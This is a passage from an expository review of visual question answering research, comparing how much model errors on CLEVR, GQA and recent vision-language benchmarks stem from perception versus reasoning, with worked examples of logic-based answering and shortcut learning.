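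Hudson and Manning (2018), in *Compositional Attention Networks for Machine Reasoning*, designed MAC to work in explicit steps. At each step, the network selects part of the question, uses it and what it has found so far to retrieve matching information from the image, and updates its memory. In one example, it attends first to a tiny blue block, then to the sphere in front of that block, and finally to the purple cylinder the question is about.

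The 2016 results already suggested that perception wasn't the main obstacle. The attention network did well at naming an attribute of a single object, but on questions about whether two objects shared an attribute, it and every other network in the study scored about 50%, the same as guessing.

The attention network scored 52% on counting questions, and FiLM later scored 94.3% with the same grid features. Those features therefore held the information needed for counting, but the attention network had failed to extract it. Before FiLM, the features could easily have been blamed for low counting scores. Johnson and colleagues had suspected that the features given to their simpler networks, which were averaged over the whole image, held little information about number.

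High accuracy on CLEVR doesn't prove sound reasoning. In *Neural-Symbolic VQA*, Yi, Wu and colleagues (2018) examined the program-generating system from the table after training it on 9,000 program labels instead of 700,000. It recovered only about half of the correct programs, but Perez and colleagues list its accuracy at that level of supervision as 88.6%, so many of its right answers came from wrong programs.

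### What NS-VQA separated

Yi and colleagues built NS-VQA, the last system in the table, to separate perception from reasoning completely. A scene parser turns the image into a list of objects with their shape, size, colour, material and position. A question parser turns the question into a program, and ordinary Python code runs the program on the list. The scene parser was trained on 4,000 annotated scenes, so NS-VQA differs from MAC in both vision and answering, and its extra 0.9 points can't be credited to either one alone.

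Yi and colleagues' other experiments are more informative because they changed one part at a time. With the same scene parser, accuracy was 74.4% when the question parser started from 90 example programs, 89.5% with 180 and 99.8% with 270. The 25-point gain came entirely from translating questions into programs more accurately. Accuracy was also lower, at most about 68%, on questions that people had written freely about CLEVR images.

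One variant of CLEVR gives cubes and cylinders different colours in training and swaps them at test time. NS-VQA's accuracy fell from 99.8% to 63.9% after the swap because its scene parser had learned to infer shape from colour. When Yi and colleagues replaced the shape recogniser with one that used only greyscale images, accuracy on the swapped colours rose to 98.4%, with no change to the question parser or the program code.

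The design also answered questions about scenes from the video game Minecraft, which have more varied objects that often hide one another, with 87.3% accuracy. Most of the errors came from misperceiving heavily hidden objects. So perception limits even a system with exact logic when scenes are harder to read.

### Why photographs and rendered scenes disagree

The simple model described earlier, in which a score is the chance $p$ of reading the facts correctly times the chance $r$ of deriving the answer from them, explains most of the conflict. On CLEVR, $p$ is close to 1 for any reasonable vision model, so nearly all errors come from deriving the answer, and only a better answering network can remove them. *Understanding in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) likewise notes that CLEVR requires a lot of reasoning about language but little visual understanding.

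In photographs, $p$ is far from 1. CLEVR has 96 possible combinations of shape, size, material and colour, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that even a vocabulary of 317 object types was too small for VQA. Their new detector scored only 13.8 out of 100 on average precision for Visual Genome objects, although missing annotations make the detector look worse than it is. Questions about photographs are also simpler than CLEVR's, and people can often answer them at a glance. Compared with CLEVR, photographs therefore leave more errors for better vision to fix and fewer for better multi-step reasoning.

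The choice of dataset therefore largely determines whether the visual features or the answering network gets the credit, and neither result settles what limited VQA systems in general. Johnson and colleagues warned that a hand-built system could do well on CLEVR but fail in the real world, and they recommended using CLEVR only together with other datasets. CLEVR also no longer separates good systems from each other. *NeSyCoCo* (2024) lists scores of 99.7% for both a system with explicit logic and one without.

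### ViperGPT and the credit for its parts

Once language models could write code, *ViperGPT* (2023) applied the idea behind NS-VQA to photographs. It gives a language model a question and a list of functions, and the model writes a Python program that calls them. To count black cats, the program calls an object detector to find the cats, checks whether each one is black, and returns the number. One function calls BLIP-2, a VLM that can answer questions about images on its own, so a gain over BLIP-2 looks like a gain from reasoning in explicit steps.

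*Analyzing Modular Approaches for Visual Question Decomposition* (Khandelwal, Pavlick and Sun, 2023) examined where ViperGPT's gain over BLIP-2 came from. ViperGPT's published scores were 6.2 points above the paper's own run of BLIP-2 on GQA, a dataset of multi-step questions about photographs, and 11.1 points above it on OK-VQA, whose questions need outside knowledge. But ViperGPT had used a different selection of modules for each dataset. When Khandelwal and colleagues gave it the full set for both, it led BLIP-2 by only 2.1 points on GQA and trailed it by 3.6 on OK-VQA.

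Khandelwal and colleagues conclude that the gain came from choosing modules to suit each task. These included a language model for general knowledge as well as visual modules. The evidence is less direct than a clean ablation, because the prompts for each dataset were not public and they had to compare their own runs with published scores. Differences in the prompts could explain part of the drop. The size of the gain also depends on the baseline. BLIP-2's published scores were higher than the ones they measured, and against those published scores ViperGPT's original lead was only 3.4 and 6.0 points.

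Removing modules gave a less clear result. On questions with free-form answers, ViperGPT kept 95% of its performance with BLIP-2 as its only module. Without BLIP-2, it kept 84% when a language model judged whether each answer was acceptable, which suggests that the other modules could largely replace BLIP-2. But on the datasets' own scoring, which compares answers with those of human annotators, it kept only about half, and its score on OK-VQA fell from 37.2% to 7.7%.

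Explicit decomposition did help in one case. On the multiple-choice version of A-OKVQA, which requires common sense and knowledge, BLIP-2 scored 26.2% alone and ViperGPT with all its modules scored 52.9%. The gain did not require code. Khandelwal and colleagues instead had a language model ask BLIP-2 follow-up questions in plain English, and this method scored 4 points higher on the same benchmark than a comparable version of ViperGPT.

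### What a swap means without a detector

BLIP-2, an early example of the VLM design that replaced object detectors, uses a learned projection to connect an image encoder to a pre-trained language model. The best VQA v2 system in the survey by de Faria and colleagues used one type of large pre-trained transformer to process both images and text.

Jiang and colleagues had already shown in 2020 that a feature swap is weaker evidence when the vision model and the answering network are trained together. They could train the two jointly because grid features need no boxes. With frozen features, the vision model trained on Visual Genome led the one trained on ImageNet by 3.1 points. After joint training on VQA questions, the lead was 1.5 points. The joint training had made up about half of the difference that a feature swap would have attributed to the Visual Genome labels.

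Replacing the vision encoder in a vision-language model means retraining at least the projection, and the language-model layers that process the visual tokens also do the reasoning. Giving the same model more visual tokens per image, with all weights fixed, is a cleaner intervention.

Ding and colleagues tested InternVL3.5-8B with fewer and more visual tokens, both when it answered directly and when it wrote a chain of thought first, which gives a two-by-two table like VinVL's. More visual tokens added 16.7 points to direct answers but only 3.1 points with a chain of thought. The interaction is −13.6 points, compared with −0.38 for VinVL. The experiment covers one model and one type of question, but for that model, the value of better visual input depends on how it goes on to reason.

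## What happens on GQA when a logic program is given the true scene?

A perfect-perception test gives a system the true scene, whereas a feature swap replaces one imperfect view of an image with another. The true scene is easy to supply for CLEVR, because the software that drew each scene also stored a list of its objects. For photographs, people have to write the list. GQA, the dataset of multi-step questions used to test ViperGPT, has such lists, and in 2020 Amizadeh and colleagues used them to test a system that reasons by fixed rules of logic.

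### How GQA makes its questions

Hudson and Manning (2019) built GQA from Visual Genome's scene graphs, which list the objects in a photograph, each with a box marking its position, a few attributes such as "red" or "wooden", and relations to other objects such as "on" or "holding". Annotators had written these labels in their own words, so Hudson and Manning merged synonyms and removed odd relations, such as a hand "hugging" a bear, leaving 1,740 objects, 620 attributes and 330 relations. They also added left and right relations automatically, and used object detectors to check that an object was unique or absent when a question depended on it.

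A program then filled 524 sentence patterns with material from the graphs. Every question comes with the steps that lead to its answer. For "What color is the apple on the white table?", the steps are to select the tables, keep the white ones, find the apple on them and report its colour. About 86% of the questions need two or three steps. The dataset has no counting or "why" questions.

The process produced 22 million questions about 113,000 photographs. Hudson and Manning cut these to 1.7 million, mostly by dropping questions with common answers so that guesses would be right less often. A network given only the question still scored 41.1% on the test set. MAC, the step-by-step network that reached 98.9% on CLEVR, scored 54.1%, and people scored 89.3%.

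### From a question to a formula

Amizadeh and colleagues translate each question into first-order logic, a formal language for statements about objects. "Is there a chair to the left of all other objects?" becomes

$$\exists X\, \forall Y : \text{Chair}(X) \wedge \text{Left}(X, Y)$$

This means that some object $X$ is a chair and is to the left of every other object $Y$, since an object is not to the left of itself. "Chair" and "Left" are predicates, which are properties or relations that are true or false of particular objects.

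A small neural network called the visual oracle supplies the visual information. It takes a word such as "chair" and the detector's features for an object, and outputs the probability that the word applies to the object. For a relation such as "left", it takes the features of two objects.

Fixed arithmetic does the rest. "And" multiplies two probabilities, and "not" subtracts a probability from one. If $a_1, \dots, a_N$ are the probabilities that a statement holds for each of $N$ objects, the rules for "all" and "exists" are

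$$P(\text{all}) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} a_i, \qquad P(\text{exists}) = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{N} (1 - a_i)$$

A statement is true of all objects if it fails for none of them, and true of at least one object if it does not fail for all of them. Both rules assume that the probabilities for different objects are independent given the features.

Suppose a room has a chair on the left, a stool in the middle and a lamp on the right, and the oracle gives the probabilities in the second and third columns.

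| Object | Is a chair | Is left of each other object | Is left of all others | Is a chair and left of all others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | 0.90 | 0.8 (stool), 0.9 (lamp) | 0.72 | 0.648 |
| Stool | 0.40 | 0.2 (chair), 0.9 (lamp) | 0.18 | 0.072 |
| Lamp | 0.05 | 0.1 (chair), 0.1 (stool) | 0.01 | 0.0005 |

The fourth column applies the rule for "all", and the fifth multiplies it by the second. The rule for "exists" then combines the fifth column:

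$$1 - (1 - 0.648)(1 - 0.072)(1 - 0.0005) \approx 0.67$$

With a threshold of 0.5, the answer is "yes". If the chair stood in shadow and the oracle gave it only a 0.6 chance of being a chair, the same logic would produce 0.47 and the answer "no".

For an open question such as "What color is the chair?", the system computes a probability for each plausible colour and picks the highest.

During training, the system compares its answers with the correct ones and passes the error back through the formula. This adjusts only the oracle, because the arithmetic has no trainable parameters. Amizadeh and colleagues therefore credit the system's correct answers to perception.

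### The true scene against the detector

The perfect-perception test replaced the oracle with a lookup in GQA's true scene graph, so each predicate was either true or false. The system also received GQA's own programs, so it didn't have to interpret the questions. It scored 96% on the validation set. Amizadeh and colleagues inspected the other 4% by hand and found that almost all involved errors in the scene graph or the program.

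They then trained the oracle on features from an object detector and kept the true programs. Accuracy on test-dev, a smaller public test set, was 51.86% overall, 65.08% on binary questions, which have two possible answers, and 42.73% on open ones. They concluded that how well models do on GQA depends mainly on perception.

The 44-point gap between these scores somewhat overstates the effect, because the validation set is easier. *Object-Centric Diagnosis of Visual Reasoning* (Yang, Mao and colleagues, 2020) lists several models that scored 4 to 12 points higher on validation than on the test set. Yang, Mao and colleagues also ran a similar comparison entirely on validation questions, in which a logic system scored 40.49% with scene graphs a model predicted from the photographs and 95.26% with the true ones.

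### Hard and easy questions

Amizadeh and colleagues made the split described earlier from the 51.86% run, putting the 48.14% of test-dev questions it missed in the hard set. They then tested two trained models that use the same detector features, MAC and LXMERT. LXMERT is a Transformer pre-trained on large collections of images and text.

Multiplying a model's accuracy on each set by the size of the set gives the points that the set contributes to the model's total.

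| Model | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on hard set | Points from hard set | Error on easy set | Points from easy set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAC | 55.37% | 30.54% | 14.7 | 23.70% | 39.6 |
| LXMERT | 61.07% | 38.43% | 18.5 | 17.87% | 42.6 |

Roughly 18 of LXMERT's 61 points come from questions that the logic program answered incorrectly. Amizadeh and colleagues count these points as reasoning. The published figures are slightly inconsistent, since LXMERT's points add up to its overall score but MAC's fall about one point short.

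LXMERT also lost 9.3 points on questions that the logic had answered correctly from the same features. A system that always chose correctly between the logic and LXMERT would score 51.86 + 18.5, or about 70%, with no change to the detector.

### Adjusting probabilities to the question

Amizadeh and colleagues also tried to make the logic system itself better at handling uncertain perception. After each step of the formula, a calibration function replaces the probability $\alpha$ of each object with a new one, $C(\alpha)$. The rule is easiest to read in terms of odds, the chance that a statement is true divided by the chance that it is false:

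$$\frac{C(\alpha)}{1 - C(\alpha)} = \frac{c}{1 - c} \cdot \frac{\alpha^{a}}{d\,(1 - \alpha)^{b}}$$

A second small network reads the predicates in the question and sets $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$. With $a = b = d = 1$ and $c = 0.5$, the function leaves the probabilities unchanged. A higher $c$ raises every probability, as if the system had learned that statements of this kind are usually true.

In the shadowed room, the chair's value in the last column of the table is 0.6 × 0.72 = 0.432. Applying the function to that column with $c = 0.7$ raises the value to 0.64 and the final result from 0.47 to 0.70. The answer changes back to "yes", even though the system's perception of the chair has not improved.

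This run used a trained parser instead of the true programs, which lowered the starting score only slightly, from 51.86% to 51.45%. Calibration raised it to 54.76%. All of the gain came from binary questions, which rose from 64.65% to 71.99%, while open questions stayed at 41.22%. Accuracy on the hard set rose from 1.81% to 12.91%, but error on the easy set also rose, from 2.39% to 6.32%. Weighted by set size, these changes added 5.3 points to the overall score on hard questions and subtracted 2.0 on easy ones.

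On hard binary questions, the calibrated system was right 37.82% of the time, compared with about 50% for random guessing. The hard questions are those the logic got wrong without calibration, so calibration had to reverse the answer to get one right. Some of its corrections look sensible. In one photograph, the oracle gave "lamp" a low probability because the lamp was close in colour to its background, and calibration raised it because the question also mentioned books. This could be reasoning from context or a learned expectation that lamps stand near books, and Amizadeh and colleagues acknowledge that the method draws on language priors.

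### The scene graph as an answer key

The 96% result is weak evidence of how hard GQA's questions are to reason about. Hudson and Manning derived both the questions and the answers from the scene graphs, so running the matching programs on the same graphs should recover nearly every answer, however hard a question would be for a person or a neural network. The result is mainly a check that the logic works as intended, which is how Amizadeh and colleagues first describe it.

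Systems that had to work out the steps for themselves are better evidence. Yang and colleagues' 95.26% came from a system that used a trained parser to translate each question into a program. Damodaran, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Role of Scene Graphs in Visual Question Answering*, gave MAC the true scene graphs and the plain text of the questions, and it scored 94.5%. Liang, Jiang and Liu (2021), in *GraphVQA*, reached 94.78% with a network that passes messages between the objects in the graph. So the supplied programs weren't essential. But all of these systems learned from GQA's 524 patterns, and they would probably do worse on questions people worded freely, as NS-VQA did on CLEVR.

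Other networks did much worse with the true scene. A graph network by Nuthalapati and Chandradevan scored 77.87%. Damodaran and colleagues also gave the true graphs to a simpler network that attends to the objects once instead of in several steps. It scored 66.4%. Combining their results with Hudson and Manning's score for MAC gives a two-by-two table like the one for VinVL.

| | Single attention step | MAC |
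|---|---|---|
| Detector features (test set) | 48.0% | 54.1% |
| True scene graph (validation set) | 66.4% | 94.5% |

Replacing the simpler network with MAC adds about 6 points with detector features and 28 with the true scene. The rows use different question sets and come from two research groups, but neither difference is likely to explain a 22-point gap between the gains. The simpler network gains 18 points from the true scene but still gets a third of the questions wrong, so the conclusion that perception is the main factor applies only to systems that reason well enough to use the facts.

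A true scene graph also gives a system more than a perfect view of the photograph would, because it uses the annotators' own words and GQA accepts only one answer per question. Yang and colleagues found that GQA marks "child" wrong if the annotator wrote "boy". For "What is in the sky?", their system could reasonably answer "man" or "snowboard", but GQA accepts only one. A system given the true graph avoids both problems without any improvement in perception.

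This may partly explain why the logic program with true graphs scored higher than people, who had to look at the photographs. In *Scene Graph Reasoning for Visual Question Answering*, Hildebrandt, Li and colleagues (2020) trained a system to answer by moving from object to object through the true graph. It scored 90.63%, also slightly above people's 89.3%. The researchers warn that the two figures are not directly comparable because the people answered a different set of questions.

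### What the hard set measures

Amizadeh and colleagues treat a wrong answer from the logic as a sign that the detector's features lack the necessary information. But the oracle might have failed to extract information that was there. It has only three hidden layers, and it learned only from final answers.

Yang and colleagues show how much the training method matters. Their logic system, which like Amizadeh and colleagues' works with probabilities, scored 43.94% on validation when trained without guidance on the intermediate steps, and 58.49% when also trained on which objects each step should select. The added training improved both the system's perception and its use of what it perceived, so the gain can't be attributed to either alone. But it means that training the system differently would have moved many questions from the hard set to the easy one.

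Combining probabilities can also produce a wrong answer when the features are adequate. Suppose a room has twenty objects and no cup, and the oracle gives each object a 0.05 chance of being a cup. Each estimate is nearly right, but the rule for "exists" gives $1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$, so the system answers that there is a cup. Training may prevent this by teaching the oracle to output lower probabilities. The true scene graph removes the problem because every probability is 0 or 1. The 96% run therefore removed both the difficulty of seeing the scene and that of reasoning from uncertain information about it.

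Some hard questions can't be answered from the photograph, so a model can only get them right by guessing. Amizadeh and colleagues show one about the colour and length of a boy's hair, which isn't visible in the picture. Another is about the colour of an umbrella that looks black even to people, but GQA's answer is "blue".

The easy set also includes questions that the logic answered by luck. If it picked at random on the binary questions it couldn't work out, the guessing correction used earlier for blind scores implies that it derived the answer to only about 30% of all binary questions. The other 35 points of its 65.08% would be lucky guesses, and the easy set would contain many questions that can't be answered from the features. The assumption of random guessing is crude, because the oracle often has partial information. The open questions are more reliable, since lucky guesses are rarer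 there. MAC missed 26.70% of the open questions that the logic had answered correctly, and LXMERT missed 22.92%. These misses are the study's best evidence that trained models failed to use facts present in the features.

The largest doubt about the hard set is whether its questions can be answered without the image. Amizadeh and colleagues tested MAC, LXMERT and their own system on it, but no question-only network. The closest comparison is Hudson and Manning's question-only network, which they tested on the whole test set.

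| | Open questions | Binary questions |
|---|---|---|
| Question-only network, whole test set | 22.7% | 61.9% |
| MAC, hard set | 18.1% | 58.8% |
| LXMERT, hard set | 25.3% | 63.0% |

On the hard questions, MAC scored slightly lower than the network without images did on GQA as a whole, and LXMERT scored slightly higher. When Yang and colleagues replaced the visual features with random ones, three trained models still scored 33–38% on validation questions, while a logic system that works with fixed labels fell to 7%. LXMERT's 38.43% on the hard set is therefore about what a model can score without useful visual information.

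This doesn't prove that LXMERT was guessing, because the hard set may contain more questions with unusual answers, on which a question-only network would score below its average. There is also some evidence that LXMERT did more than guess. GQA measures consistency by checking whether a model that answers a question correctly also answers related questions whose answers follow from it. For example, a model that correctly says there is a red apple to the left of a plate should also say that the plate is to the right of an apple. LXMERT's consistency on the hard set was 81.05%, compared with 68.68% for the question-only network on the whole test set. MAC's consistency on the hard set was 71.04%, only slightly higher than the question-only network's. So LXMERT probably got some of its correct answers from the image, but there is no good estimate of how many of its 18.5 points these make up.

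### What limits a score and what raises it

Given these objections, the evidence supports a narrower conclusion than the original one. If a system can already handle GQA's patterned questions, giving it the annotators' description of the scene removes most of its errors. This is true whether the system uses supplied programs, a trained parser or a network without programs.

Damodaran and colleagues' experiments also show that the missing facts are mostly relations between objects. The graphs their model generated from photographs included 13 of the 16 objects in an average true graph, but only one or two matching relations. Removing the names of the relations from the true graphs cut MAC's accuracy from 94.5% to 85.1%. Removing them from the generated graphs made almost no difference (52.9% and 53.2%), so the generated relations were nearly useless. Yang and colleagues similarly found that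 more than 75% of their system's failures involved a step from one object to another.

Randomly corrupting the true graphs lowered accuracy gradually. MAC, trained only on true graphs, scored 86.1% at the lightest of four corruption levels and 66.2% at the heaviest. It scored 46.1% on generated graphs, partly because it had never trained on them.

A perfect-perception test measures how much a system could still gain from knowing the true scene, not how much improvements in perception have already contributed. So these results don't show that better perception produced the gains on GQA up to 2020, although Amizadeh and colleagues wrote that perception was driving recent advances. In their comparison, MAC and LXMERT used the same detector features, so the 5.7-point gap between them can't come from a better detector. It comes from LXMERT's design and pre-training, which may have improved its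 object recognition, its reasoning, its guesses, or all three.

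## Does poor vision teach a model to guess instead of reason?

The logic experiments on GQA measured how much accuracy a trained system loses by misperceiving images. In *How Transferable are Reasoning Patterns in VQA?*, Kervadec and colleagues argue that misperception also does harm during training. They think unreliable visual input is the main obstacle to a network learning to reason, because it makes statistical shortcuts easier to learn. If they are right, poor perception during training causes some apparent reasoning failures.

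*VisQA* (Jaunet, Kervadec and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a photograph with a knife near the bottom and the question "Is the knife in the top part of the photo?" The object detector missed the knife, so the answering network received a list of objects without one. The network answered "yes" with more than 95% confidence.

For questions of this kind in GQA, the right answer is "no" 67% of the time. Suppose that the detector misses 40% of the knives in the training photographs. A network that looks for the knife and answers "no" when it finds none scores 67 + 0.6 × 33 ≈ 87%, while one that always answers "no" scores 67%. With a perfect detector, looking would score 100%, so the missed knives cut the advantage of looking from 33 points to 20. Mislabelled objects cut it further, because looking then sometimes produces a wrong answer.

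Even with poor vision, using the image still improves accuracy, so an ideal learner would keep using it. The hypothesis therefore depends on how networks learn in practice. A network can easily learn to answer "no" from the question's wording, and if it has less to gain from using the image, it may never learn the harder rule of answering from what the image shows. The knife example fits the hypothesis poorly because the network gave the less common answer.

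### Separating rare answers from common ones

Testing the hypothesis requires questions on which guessing fails. *Roses are Red, Violets are Blue... But Should VQA expect Them To?* (Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues, 2020) introduces such a test, GQA-OOD (for "out of distribution"), made by sorting GQA's validation and test questions. Unlike VQA-CP, it keeps the original training questions, so models learn from the dataset's ordinary biases.

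They group questions by type and subject, such as questions about the colour of roses. For each group with $d$ different answers, where answer $i$ makes up a share $p_i$, they compute a normalised entropy:

$$\bar{e} = \frac{-\sum_{i=1}^{d} p_i \log p_i}{\log d}$$

This measure equals 1 when all the answers in a group are equally common, and only groups that score below 0.9 are kept. Within a group, an answer counts as rare if it occurs at most $\alpha = 1.2$ times as often as the average answer.

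An invented group of 100 rose questions has 70 answers of "red", 15 of "pink", 10 of "white" and 5 of "blue". Its normalised entropy is 0.66, so the group is kept. Each answer occurs 25 times on average, which puts the limit for rare answers at 30, so "red" is common and the other three are rare. Lowering $\alpha$ to 0.3 reduces the limit to 7.5, so only "blue" still counts as rare.

On the test questions, LXMERT scored 57.7% when the right answer was common and 49.8% when it was rare. As the hypothesis predicts, it gave a common answer to 25% of the questions whose right answer was rare, and to 42% when $\alpha$ was 0.3. Kervadec and colleagues also tried three training methods that discourage reliance on answer statistics, but these did not make a detector-based network reason. All three lowered its accuracy on rare answers, from 42.1% to between 30.8% and 35.7%.

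### Training with perfect sight

In the 2021 experiment, Kervadec and colleagues twice trained a compact version of the LXMERT transformer, with 26 million parameters instead of 212 million. One copy received a detector's features, and the other received the true boxes and object classes that annotators had recorded.

The paper shows the two models' accuracy on rare and common answers only as curves. From these, de Faria and colleagues estimate about 80% and 22% on rare answers, and close to 90% and 60% on common ones. Jaunet and colleagues, who include several of the original researchers, give about 80% and 20% for rare answers.

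The 22% figure applies only to the very rarest answers. Using the standard definition of rare ($\alpha$ = 1.2), *Supervising the Transfer of Reasoning Patterns in VQA* (Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues, 2021) reports that a network of the same size with object-detector input scored 46.9% on rare answers in the validation set. If the perfect-sight model stays between 80% and 90% throughout, its lead under that definition is between 33 and 43 points, not 58.

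Even this smaller gap mixes two effects. The detector-fed model may have learned to guess during training, but its input also still omits the knife at test time. A model that reasoned perfectly from the same features would also have to guess in such cases, and it would guess the common answer. The gap is therefore an upper limit on the damage done in training.

### Are class labels an easier problem?

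Class labels also simplify the task in ways unrelated to detection errors. GQA's questions use the annotators' words, so "knife" in a question corresponds to exactly one code in the input, whereas a detector's 2,048 numbers differ from one knife to the next. Some answers are also in the input. The answer to one GQA-OOD question, "Which kind of clothing is white?", is "glove". A perfect-sight model got this right, while the detector-based models gave answers such as "coat" and "jacket". But the perfect-sight model only had to find the white item and copy its label, and a rare label is hardly more difficult to copy than a common one. Copying would therefore give similar accuracy on rare and common answers even if the model reasoned no better.

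The model that answered "glove" was the 2020 version. Kervadec and colleagues also gave it each object's attributes and relations to other objects, in effect the whole scene graph.

A word-like format may not be enough by itself. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, described each object to their models with word vectors for its name, attributes and location. Their version of LXMERT scored 65.5% on common answers and 47.1% on rare ones, far below the perfect-sight model, which suggests that the descriptions contained many errors. If so, the accuracy of the labels matters as well as their simplicity, but no experiment here varies the two separately.

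Kervadec and colleagues' caveat that accuracy on rare answers doesn't prove reasoning also applies to the perfect-sight model. Reich and Schultz object to the measure itself. They argue that a properly derived answer requires both sound reasoning and reliance on the relevant part of the image, so accuracy on rare answers doesn't measure reasoning alone. They also tested whether models' answers depended on the relevant regions. LXMERT answered 47.1% of rare-answer questions correctly. That total comprises 16.1 percentage points from answers that depended on the relevant regions and 31.0 from answers that didn't.

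So about two thirds of the model's correct rare answers fail the check. The check may be wrong in some of these cases, since earlier work by the same researchers found that such measurements depend heavily on the quality of the region annotations. The researchers also tested only ordinary models, so the result weakens GQA-OOD as a test of reasoning but doesn't show how the perfect-sight model gets its answers.

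### What attention shows

A transformer computes many sets of attention weights in parallel, each in a component called a head. Kervadec and colleagues counted how many words or objects make up 90% of each head's attention, so a low count means a narrow focus. They report that the focus of heads attending to words varied more with the type of question than that of most heads attending to objects.

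The knife photograph is easier to interpret because the knife was missing from the detector-fed model's input. Jaunet and colleagues found an attention head in the perfect-sight model that linked the word "knife" to the knife. No head in the detector-fed model did, and one linked the word to many objects, mostly fruit. That isn't a sign of bad habits, because the model had no correct object to link to.

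A third model started from the perfect-sight model's weights and then trained on detector features. It linked "knife" to two boxes showing the knife's handle and correctly answered "no". The detector had therefore supplied enough information to answer the question, but the ordinary model had failed to use it.

### Transferring what the perfect-sight model learned

The experiment that produced that third model is the study's most useful because it keeps the test input the same. The researchers first train a network on true scenes. They then copy its weights into a network that takes detector features, optionally pre-train that network on general tasks such as predicting masked words and objects, and train it on GQA questions. Any gain over a network trained only on detector features must come from the difference in training.

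De Faria and colleagues report that the gain on GQA was 4.4 points without general pre-training and 1 point with it. Kervadec and colleagues repeat the comparison in the follow-up paper.

| Training before the final stage | GQA-OOD, rare answers | GQA-OOD, common answers | GQA test-dev |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.9% | 49.5% | 52.4% |
| True scenes | 48.2% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| General pre-training | 47.5% | 55.2% | 58.5% |
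| True scenes, then general pre-training | 47.1% | 54.8% | 58.4% |

Starting from true scenes added 5.3 points on rare answers, so some of the harm from poor vision does happen in training. But it also added 5.1 points on common answers. If the transfer had mainly replaced guessing with reasoning, rare answers should have gained much more, because guessing already does well on common ones. The similar gains look more like a general improvement.

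General pre-training, which involves no true scenes, helped about as much, and true scenes gave no further gain after it. The follow-up used GQA's larger unbalanced question set for this pre-training, which may be why the earlier 1-point gain disappeared. Poor vision seems to hold back a small network trained only on GQA questions, but training on more data, and more varied data, removes most of that disadvantage.

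Kervadec and colleagues believe that the perfect-sight model loses much of its ability when its input changes from clean to noisy. Another explanation is that the detector's features contain too little for that ability to work on. The follow-up offers evidence for both. The researchers trained the network to predict the reasoning steps and the objects each step concerns, along with the answer. Without transfer or pre-training, this raised rare-answer accuracy on the validation set from 46.9% to 49.9%, but only to 47.3% when the network predicted everything except the objects. So the features did hold facts that the network had not learned to use, and most of the benefit came from showing it which objects mattered.

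The benefit shrank when the methods were combined. Predicting the steps raised the transferred network's rare-answer score from 48.2% to 48.8%. With general pre-training as well, the score was 48.0%, compared with 47.5% for pre-training alone, a difference within the variation between runs. Replacing the old detector's features with VinVL's produced a larger gain, raising the transferred network's accuracy on GQA from 57.0% to 59.6%.

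### Right answers without the facts behind them

Another way to detect guessing is to examine individual answers. Selvaraju and colleagues took reasoning questions from the VQA dataset and had trained workers write the perception questions that each one depends on. For "Is this giraffe at the zoo?", one perception question was "Is there a fence?" The collection has about 239,000 of these sub-questions.

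Other workers tried to answer each reasoning question from only its sub-questions and their answers, to check that the sub-questions covered what was needed. At least two of three workers got the reasoning question right in 89.3% of cases, compared with 52% when they had no visual information.

"SQuINTing at VQA Models" tested a model called Pythia on reasoning questions and on sub-questions about what the image shows. In 28% of the cases where Pythia answered the reasoning question correctly, it got the sub-question wrong. The paper then trained Pythia further with SQuINT, which teaches the model to answer both questions and to attend to the same image regions for both.

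| Reasoning question | Sub-question | Pythia | Pythia with SQuINT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 50.1% | 53.9% |
| Right | Wrong | 19.7% | 16.2% |
| Wrong | Right | 17.4% | 19.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 12.8% | 10.5% |

The further training reduced the share of correct reasoning answers that were inconsistent from 28% to 23%. The table also shows that the two abilities are only loosely connected. Before the training, Pythia answered 72% of the sub-questions correctly when it got the reasoning question right and 58% when it got the reasoning question wrong. Afterwards, the figures were 77% and 65%, narrowing the gap from 14 points to 12. The model got better at sub-questions in general, but its reasoning answers did not become more closely tied to them.

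Accuracy rose by almost 6 points on the sub-questions but only from 69.6% to 69.9% on the reasoning questions. On a version of the sub-questions balanced so that common answers don't help, consistency barely changed (75.7% to 75.8%). Much of the apparent improvement may therefore come from learning which answers to sub-questions are common.

A wrong sub-answer doesn't prove that the model guessed. Selvaraju and colleagues note that the model might judge a banana ripe from its black spots while wrongly answering whether the banana is mostly yellow, or it might see the yellow and not connect it with the word. The test also doesn't show that poor vision caused the inconsistency, because they didn't compare Pythia with a copy trained on true scenes.

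### Since 2021

Several studies of current VLMs separate perception from shortcuts during training or use, because training on final answers may mix up the two.

- *Unbiased Visual Reasoning with Controlled Visual Inputs* (2025) keeps the image away from the reasoner, a language model that must ask a separate perception module simple questions and work from its short text replies.
- *Improving Reasoning in Vision-Language Models via Perception Verified Self-Training* (2026) has a model describe the image before reasoning about it, to break habits such as assuming that a television comes with a remote control.
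- *From Seeing to Thinking* (2026) trains Qwen3-VL-8B in stages, with perception first, then reasoning over text, and then reasoning over images.

The text stage resembles perfect-sight training, since the model practises reasoning on input it can't misperceive. But none of the three studies directly repeats the 2021 experiment by training one copy of a current VLM on true scenes and another on images, then comparing how much each one guesses. Another study may have done so.

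*Beyond Perceptual Shortcuts* (2026) reports a shortcut that doesn't depend on poor vision. The researchers used CLEVRER, a set of videos of colliding objects, with questions about what would happen if one object were absent. Some of these questions require inference, but a model can answer others by noticing that two objects never touch in the original video. After reinforcement learning on 1,000 examples of both kinds, models of 3 and 7 billion parameters had become worse at the questions that require inference. Because the shortcut relied on accurate perception, better vision alone would not have removed the incentive to take it.

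## How many of today's failures begin with misreading the image?

Researchers usually can't retrain a finished VLM on true scenes or swap its parts, but they can go through its wrong answers one at a time. A person or another model compares the written reasoning with the image and decides which step went wrong, and therefore whether the error counts as perception or reasoning.

*From Seeing to Thinking* describes a typical perceptual error. A model working on a geometry problem assigned the side of length 73 to the wrong angle. It went back to the diagram several times and repeated the mistake each time.

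### Counts for visual mathematics

The same study had Claude Haiku 4.5 look for perception errors in Qwen3-VL-8B's wrong answers on three sets of visual mathematics problems, MathVista, MathVision and WeMath. Haiku found them in 86.9% of those answers. It flagged 857 of the model's 3,044 total answers, which matches that percentage if about 986 were wrong.

The researchers checked 40 of Haiku's judgements, chosen at random, by hand and agreed with 33. With so few cases, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be between about 70% and 90%. If all of Haiku's mistakes were false alarms, the share of failures attributed to perception would drop to about 70%.

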